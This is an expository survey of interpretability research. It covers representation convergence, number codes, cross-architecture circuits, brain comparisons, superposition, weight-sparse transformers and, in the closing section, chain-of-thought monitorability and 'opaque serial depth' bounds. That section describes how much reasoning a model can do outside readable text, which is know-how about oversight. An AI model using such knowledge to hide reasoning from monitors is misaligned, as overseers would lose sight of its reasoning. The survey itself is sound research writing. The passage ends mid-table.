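Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number. The vectors may have different lengths, and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other. Kernel alignment avoids this problem by comparing the similarities that each network assigns to pairs of inputs. For photographs x and their captions y, the two tables of similarities, called kernels, are

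K_image(i, j) = f_image(xᵢ) · f_image(xⱼ)

K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

If both networks represent item 3 as more similar to item 8 than to item 20, their kernels agree on that comparison even if the vectors look nothing alike.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured agreement with mutual nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 photographs, they found the ten others that the image network placed closest to it. They did the same for the photographs' captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. A score of 1 means that all of them match, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The score rose as language models got better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

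Larger networks can also look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with what they learned, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Some measures give a positive score even to random vectors, and the score grows with the length of the vectors. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, and recalculating the best score many times. They then rescaled the real score:

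calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a score that shuffled captions rarely exceed, and anything below it counts as zero.

After the correction, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole kernels, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. Better models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

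The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and checked which links appeared in both networks. This overlap also grew with model ability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

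*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raised the more serious problem that 1,024 photographs are too few. In such a small collection, two networks may both match a car to another car because nothing closer is available. With millions of photographs, the image network might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so the harder test doesn't explain the fall.

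Image and language networks, then, share mostly broad categories. Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, to 1% of all items. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a caption's representation mixes the content of the scene with details specific to that caption, which can lower the score. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Short captions do not seem to be the whole problem, since several paragraphs of description did not close the gap.

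Some of the similarity may also come from shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights, which have learned nothing. CKA can exaggerate similarity, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that the hardware lottery may contribute to convergence. If everyone builds networks that suit the same chips, the networks could resemble each other for that reason, and the evidence that they converge because they model the same reality would look stronger than it is.

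Agreement between networks doesn't show that they are right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, two networks would agree closely if both identified cows by the grass around them.

### Number codes with the same periods

A good representation is easier to describe for numbers than for photographs. *Convergent Evolution*, by Deqing Fu and colleagues, examines the vectors that language models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform shows how strongly these vectors vary at each period as the numbers increase. A spike at period 10 means something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does.

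Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system trained on ordinary text. These included transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent designs such as Mamba and xLSTM, and older word embeddings, which assign each word a single fixed vector. The same spikes appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

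Fu and colleagues then tested whether the vectors contained the remainder in a usable form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, to predict a number's remainder after division by T. They corrected its accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% means the probe did no better than chance, and 100% means it got every answer right. For T = 10, a κ of 85% means the probe got about 87% of the last digits right.

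The table gives κ at period 10 for networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Muon and AdamW are optimizers. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks, and the LSTM is an older, nonlinear one.

| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM | Not reported | About 0% |

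The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but the probe couldn't use it. The LSTM was smaller than the other networks, with 232 million parameters instead of about 320 million, and is most fairly compared with the transformer trained with AdamW. Two of the successful networks were also recurrent, so recurrence itself wasn't the obstacle. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer, raised the LSTM's κ to 39% at period 10 and 85% at period 2.

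A simple case shows how a spike can be useless. Suppose each number n gets one value instead of a long vector:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the number 23 is at 3.002 and 33 is at 3.003. All the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, so a probe can easily separate them from the rest. With B = 100, 23 is at 203 and 33 is at 303, and numbers ending in each of the other nine digits lie between them. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so it gets no more than 10.9% right. But the average position of the numbers ending in 3 is still one unit above the average for those ending in 2. The size of the spike depends only on these averages, so it doesn't change.

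A linear probe still needs a spike to work. Without one, the average position of the numbers is the same for every last digit, so the probe has no difference to use. In the LSTM the averages did differ, but the positions of numbers with the same last digit varied enough to hide the difference.

The frequencies of numbers in the training data are enough to produce the spikes, but a usable code also depends on which words and other numbers appear nearby. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the transformer kept its spikes but the probe did no better than chance. Moving realistic sequences of numbers into unrelated text reduced κ from 85% to 29%, and limiting each stretch of text to one number reduced it to 45%.

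The codes these networks converge on partly reflect the way people write numbers. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 did little better than chance, even though divisibility by 3 is as much a property of a number as divisibility by 5. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition written in base 15, the networks learned codes with periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

The experiments varied the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer, but not the chip. Changing only the optimizer moved the transformer's κ by 13 points, more than replacing the transformer with Gated DeltaNet did. To attribute a difference in number codes to hardware, a researcher would first have to hold all of these other factors constant.

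### The same circuit in a different architecture

Two networks could use similar representations in different algorithms, so some researchers compare circuits, here the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a small transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of similar size that had the same tokenizer and training data.

Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba hardly matched. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and another Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two dictionaries for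 the same network. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random start did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single token or punctuation mark, and more complex features matched less well.

They then traced how each network repeats a pair of words. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, a language model that reads "Mrs" again can predict "Dalloway". A transformer uses two attention heads. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Dalloway" carries a record that it followed "Mrs". At the next "Mrs", the second head uses that record to find "Dalloway" and copy it.

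Mamba has no attention heads, but it does much the same thing. A short convolution combines neighbouring tokens, and one layer stores the result in the network's running state, so the network can retrieve it at the second "Mrs". Wang and colleagues located these steps by swapping internal values between runs, as Li and colleagues did with shuffles. Layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect. Mamba stores the pair one token late, at the word after "Dalloway", and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why.

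Both networks run the same algorithm if that means only storing pairs and looking them up, but the details differ. The evidence comes from one easy task in two small models, and Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by inspection. Other measurements give less support for convergence. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares Mamba and transformer circuits and reports a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their function.

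Architecture also clearly changed the algorithm in the parity experiments, where a transformer seemed to count the ones while an LSTM could keep track of whether the count was odd or even. Both kinds of network are suited to looking up a pair, but their methods diverge when a task can be solved by a long chain of updates, which suits only the LSTM.

### Brains and image networks

Comparisons between AI systems and brains vary the hardware, but they also vary the architecture, learning rule and training data. Huh and colleagues expect brains and artificial networks to converge despite these differences, because both have to extract the structure in images and sounds.

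In the early 2010s, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects had units that responded to images much like neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. In the standard test, researchers record neurons while an animal looks at pictures and find the weighted sum of a network's units that best reproduces each neuron's response. They then check whether the same weights predict the response to new pictures. Networks that had learned only to name objects did better on this test than networks trained directly to predict the neurons.

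If brains and networks are approaching the same representation, networks should keep getting closer to brains as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives this prediction from the Platonic hypothesis, along with the prediction that models trained on more tasks and more kinds of data should match brains better.

For vision, the trend has reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks predicted these neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose to about 70%. At that accuracy, they explained about half the variation in the responses, and more accurate networks explained less. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies images more accurately than people, matched the neurons about as well as a small network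 from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks rely on different features. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object. The researchers compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The two became more alike as networks improved, but then diverged again. Some accurate networks relied heavily on backgrounds or even on watermarks, which help to label photographs from the internet but wouldn't help a monkey recognise objects in a forest.

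Hardware doesn't seem to cause this divergence. When Linsley and colleagues penalized networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture than people do, the networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. Among the more accurate networks trained without that penalty, neither size, architecture, nor training data explained which ones matched the neurons best. Hardware may still have an indirect influence, because features of real visual systems such as recurrence and feedback run poorly on GPUs, and researchers have rarely tried them at a large scale.

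Predicting neural activity is also a limited test of strategy, because a network can do it without using the brain's algorithm. The ClickMe maps are a more direct test, since they concern the information each system uses, but they don't show what the system does with it.

### Errors in binding features

People and image models make some of the same errors. To tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a system has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People who have to answer very quickly sometimes report a red square when the picture contains a green square and a red circle.

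In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that process both images and text have the same difficulty. In searches like those Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models always found a target with a unique colour, even among 50 distractors. When the target was identified by a combination of colour and shape, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as more appeared.

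The models had a similar limit when counting. They were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate beyond that, and people can judge between four and six at a glance. The models counted better when the objects had different colours and shapes, which suggests that the errors come from interference between similar objects.

In another test, the models had to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. A model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, might report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors in scenes with more groups of three like this. Models did better when a picture was divided into separate images. GPT-4V identified every object's features correctly in 85% of puzzles shown as one image and in all of those shown as several.

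Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to the way a system encodes objects. To represent ten colours and ten shapes, it could use a separate code for each of the 100 combinations, or it could reuse 20 codes, one for each colour and one for each shape. Reusable codes make new combinations easier to handle, but the system can mix them up when it processes several objects at once. People avoid this by attending to one object at a time. The explanation would apply equally to neurons and transistors, so it is a good example of a shared problem producing shared errors.

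People and models may bind features differently even though they make similar mistakes. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models track objects with internal labels for their positions, whatever the objects are. They traced the models' binding errors to failures of these labels, but people's errors could have another cause. The conditions also differed, because Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe each object before answering, while people in comparable experiments had to respond at once. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

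Many other errors aren't shared at all. A person who can count 30 letters can also count 29, but GPT-4 usually couldn't.

### Can people learn machine concepts?

People can learn some strategies that differ from their own. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 differs from the method taught in school, but it takes only a minute to explain. The moves of game-playing systems, which Griffiths uses as an example of alien intelligence, are a harder test of whether people can learn such strategies.

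Lisa Schut and colleagues ran such a test in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguished the positions its chosen moves would lead to from those that inferior moves would lead to, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from a few example positions.

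Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices and tried again with new positions, and all four improved. They received no verbal definitions of the concepts, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

The study had only four players, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the puzzles. The players could also have learned to choose AlphaZero's moves without adopting its method, since a grandmaster can't search as many positions as a computer. The result shows only that people can learn some machine concepts, because the researchers had filtered out the ones that were hard to teach.

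John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will need new words for such concepts. Human words developed to describe things that matter to people, and a machine may categorize the world differently. If researchers label a feature "honesty" because it is active in honest statements, they may overlook everything else that activates it. A new word would be less misleading, and people could learn its meaning from examples and use it in conversation with the model.

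Hewitt and colleagues taught a model new words by adding tokens to its vocabulary and training only those tokens' vectors, leaving all the other weights fixed. One new word made the model's answers a requested length, and another made them more varied. Both words stand for ideas people already have, so the experiment tests whether a person can teach a word to a machine. The grandmasters had the harder task of learning a concept from a machine, and they did so without a word for it.

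## Dense hardware and the readability of circuits

People have to find a network's concepts before they can name them, and chips may make the concepts harder to find even if they don't change the network's strategy. GPUs are best suited to dense matrices, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. Dense networks tend to spread each concept over many neurons, so some of the difficulty of interpretability may be a side effect of the hardware lottery.

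### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record three concepts: French text, dogs and chess. It can't give each concept its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, do this with three colours, using these vectors:

French = (1, 0)

dogs = (−0.5, 0.87)

chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

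The directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept back, a later layer takes the dot product of the neurons' values with that concept's vector and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Values of the two neurons | Readings for French, dogs and chess |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

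A concept that appears alone is recovered perfectly. If two appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three do, the result is the same as if none had. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely coincide. If each one appears independently in 1% of passages, two or more appear together in only about 3 passages in 10,000.

Superposition means storing more concepts than there are neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. A network kept only the two most important concepts when the concepts were common, but stored more of them, with some interference between them, when they were rare. Networks that didn't replace negative values with zero never stored more than two.

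Superposition makes single neurons hard to read. In the example, a value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean dogs or chess, and a zero in the second could mean French or nothing. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

Larger layers have more room. For n concepts in d dimensions, each with a vector of length 1, the largest overlap between any two vectors is at least

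√((n − d) ÷ (d(n − 1)))

For three concepts in two dimensions this is 0.5, as in the example. For 10,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03, although real arrangements may not get that low. Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are active at once. In the best arrangements that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, the number of concepts that can be active at once, in any combination, and still be identified grows only with the square root of the number of neurons.

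The connections between concepts get mixed up too. The vectors for French and dogs have a dot product of −0.5, so a map of this layer's connections would show French text suppressing dogs, even though nothing in the task links them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these spurious connections interference weights and suspect that they are the main obstacle to mapping a whole model. Discarding small weights doesn't solve the problem, because real and spurious weights can be the same size.

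A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the directions that represent concepts is enough to produce them. If two concepts have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the vectors are perpendicular and don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their own results apply to real networks.

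### Small circuits in sparse networks

If crowding is the problem, a network with more neurons and fewer connections should be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The matrices started dense and gradually became sparser, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

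Sparsity allows much wider layers for the same number of nonzero weights. A dense 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights. If only 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, the same number of nonzero weights could connect layers nearly 65,000 neurons wide.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it while they held everything else at its average value. The circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

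One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the last token is always the same positive value, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is. The head then copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where the signal's sign makes the model favour the matching closing mark.

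The circuit has nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might have been able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. A programmer would probably add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long list would dilute the average and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would raise it, and both changes led the full model to close lists incorrectly.

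These successful predictions are better evidence that the researchers had understood the model than the circuit's size is. They also show that a readable circuit can contain an unfamiliar algorithm. Long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models, so those models may have used much the same method. If so, sparsity made the strategy easier to see without changing it.

The bracket circuit, however, is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

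### The cost of scattered weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference is due to the way GPUs multiply matrices. An H100 has special units that multiply dense tiles of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second, while its other units run at about 60 trillion.

The fast units depend on moving whole blocks of numbers in a regular pattern. A block of 128 by 256 weights contains 32,768 numbers, but at a sparsity of 1 in 1,000 only about 33 are nonzero, so loading the block mostly moves zeros. The slower units can skip the zeros, but they run at one-sixteenth the speed. By that ratio alone, they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that in practice they do so only below 1%.

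Nvidia's fast units support one kind of sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the regular pattern limits where the connections can go.

A sparse network also takes nearly as much work to train as a dense network of the same width, although it is much less capable. To determine which weights should be nonzero after the next step, the program has to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, including the weights that are currently zero. This requires multiplying two dense matrices. In addition, the optimizer keeps running averages for every weight.

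Better engineering could remove some of the inefficiency of sparse training. Many neurons stopped responding during training, and the researchers didn't use their fastest sparse routines because these didn't fit their training method. But they argue that even a chip built for sparse models would be less efficient than a dense chip, because it would need wiring to carry each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic unit. That wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

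This argument is based on chip design, and nobody has tested it by building the best possible sparse chip. It also assumes that the chip stores weights away from its arithmetic units, so it applies less clearly to a device that stores each connection where it is used, as a synapse does.

Dense networks have an advantage on any machine, because zeroing more of a network's weights makes it less capable. But when Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network larger, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The larger network would be the better choice on a machine that could skip the zeros, but processing them takes a GPU a lot of time. This is the best evidence that chips contribute to making networks hard to interpret, though it comes from small models.

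### Sparse firing and sparse wiring

Every spike uses energy, so brains benefit from sparse activity in a way that GPUs don't. If exactly 50 of 100 neurons fire, there are about 10²⁹ possible patterns, enough to carry 96 bits, or 1.9 bits per spike. If exactly five fire, there are 75 million patterns, enough to carry 26 bits, or 5.2 bits per spike. The sparser code carries less information in total but more per unit of energy used for firing. Silent neurons also need energy, so the most efficient code isn't simply the one with the fewest spikes.

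Sparse codes also suit natural images. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe small patches of photographs using as few active units as possible. Many of its units came to respond to edges at particular positions and angles, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex.

A GPU gains little from an inactive neuron, but designers can still require sparse activity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer be active at a time. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe what activated each one, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% of the time for those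 of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

A dense model with equally wide layers scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparse activity. The hardware saving is limited because the chip must calculate all 8,192 values in a layer to find the eight largest.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a narrower, dense layer to reproduce the output of a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that ordinary networks might be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones, and Korznikov's team deliberately built such a simulation.

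Sparse activity, sparse wiring and mixtures of experts are easy to confuse:

| | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity | Most neurons are silent for any given input | 8 of 8,192 neurons active |
| Sparse wiring | Most pairs of neurons are never connected | 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero |
| Mixture of experts | Most blocks of neurons don't run for a given token | DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts |

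Experts suit GPUs because the chip can skip a whole block and run the others as ordinary dense matrices. Nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, and Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that the neurons remain polysemantic. A model that uses 5% of its weights per token can therefore be as hard to read as one that uses them all.

Sparse wiring deals most directly with interference weights, because a connection that doesn't exist can't be spurious. The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives this as sparse wiring's big advantage, but calls the cost of training "terrible".

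The brain has both sparse activity and sparse wiring, yet many of its neurons are hard to interpret. One famous neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

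The number of connections per neuron may help explain the difference. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so only about one in 70 million possible connections exists, a far smaller fraction than in OpenAI's models. But an average neuron still has more than a thousand connections, whereas the main components of the quotation circuit have about ten each. Superposition may also be useful to any system with more concepts to represent than neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that even their sparse models might benefit from a little superposition.

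### Checking circuits and single weights

A small circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's comparison on three English tasks and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then made up a nonsense task where the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". Apparently, switching off enough parts of a network can create an ability that the full network never used.

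In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. The full model also did well on sentences where both people had the same gender, giving the right word an average probability of 81%. Many of the extracted circuits got these same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong, so they must have used a different rule from the full model.

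Drori mostly set the switched-off parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values, which may distort the model less. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. It weakens the evidence from circuit size more than the evidence from the bracket experiment, because the bracket predictions held for the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided searching for circuits and studied one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

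recovery = 1 − (error with the rule − normal error) ÷ (error without the weight − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, the recovery is 90%. For a good rule, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should repair little. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule kept working on new text.

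| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. In OpenAI's model, one weight mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had separate input weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

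Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules mostly used a word and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that depended on the meaning of a whole passage would have counted as unexplained. The method also identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Dense models cost much less to train than sparse ones, so researchers would like to use sparse models to understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at every stage. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code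 should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

The two models had only four layers each, and the researchers chose the signals by hand. The result shows that the sparse model's signal corresponded to something the dense model used, but not that the dense model ran the same circuit.

Some later studies start from a finished dense model and try to make it easier to read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept the weights dense but penalized attention between tokens. OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, could drop more than 99.5% of the attention links between tokens with only a small increase in prediction error. For some tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the extra training changes the model, so the simpler circuit may not be the one it used before.

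Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stayed closer to the original model. They approximated a dense matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the corresponding row of B form an intermediate unit with only a few inputs and outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to look for a circuit. The method worked on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. It also worked on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small, after some further training of the nonzero values.

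Dense networks may already be more readable than people usually assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that their feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as features from sparse autoencoders do. Even polysemantic neurons, which have no single clear meaning, can be useful for tracing a particular behaviour.

Weight-sparse training has not yet reached large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that keeping such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by comparison, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Gao and colleagues have suggested studying only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception, to reduce the computation required. They also warn that more capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that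 have no simple description, in which case even a sparse network's circuits could be too complicated for people to follow.

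## Serial reasoning inside a forward pass and in text

One forward pass of a language model allows a limited number of successive steps, so a longer calculation has to continue in the text the model writes. Similarly, a person can't follow a hundred shuffles one by one in half a second, but can write down the arrangement after each one if given a pencil and ten minutes. The shallow design that suits parallel chips may therefore lead a model to do some of its reasoning in text that people can read.

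### Why long reasoning passes through text

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers or across to later tokens, but not back down to earlier layers. Layer 31 at the next token can use what layer 30 computed at the current one, but layer 5 cannot. The only exception is the chosen token, which is fed into the first layer as the next input.

A token carries very little information. Google's small Gemma 3 1B model chooses among 262,144 tokens, so each choice conveys at most log₂ 262,144 = 18 bits. The final vector that the choice is based on contains 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much.

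Suppose a problem needs 1,000 dependent steps and one forward pass can perform at most 50. The model then needs at least 20 passes in a row and has to put its intermediate results into words at least 19 times. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives developers an unusual chance to see how an AI system reasons, though the chance is imperfect and could easily disappear.

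The same restriction lets transformers train in parallel. If developers had favoured recurrent networks, models could have kept long reasoning in their running state and would have relied less on writing it out as text.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah made the argument measurable with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. They use circuit depth instead of counting layers because researchers disagree about what a layer is. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers, mark the points where its state is readable, and find the longest path between those points. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, so they calculate the depth of one that works, which gives an upper bound.

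Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by their weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the nonlinear function (1 step), making 4.
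- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but has no nonlinear function, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening a layer adds little to this total, because adding n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n steps.

The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text it accepts |
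|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 8 steps to the 1B model, partly because only 4 of its 26 layers attend to the whole text.

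Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that using experts probably reduces depth, but the comparison is weak because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and was tested on a text of 512 tokens. In later figures from the same program, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses experts, has a bound of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of 13,750.

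Differences between architectures are much larger. The next table shows how depth grows with the number of layers L, the width D and the number of tokens T. The last column assumes that L = 100, D = T = 16,384, and all tokens are reasoning. It leaves out constant factors, so its numbers are useful only for comparing rows.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
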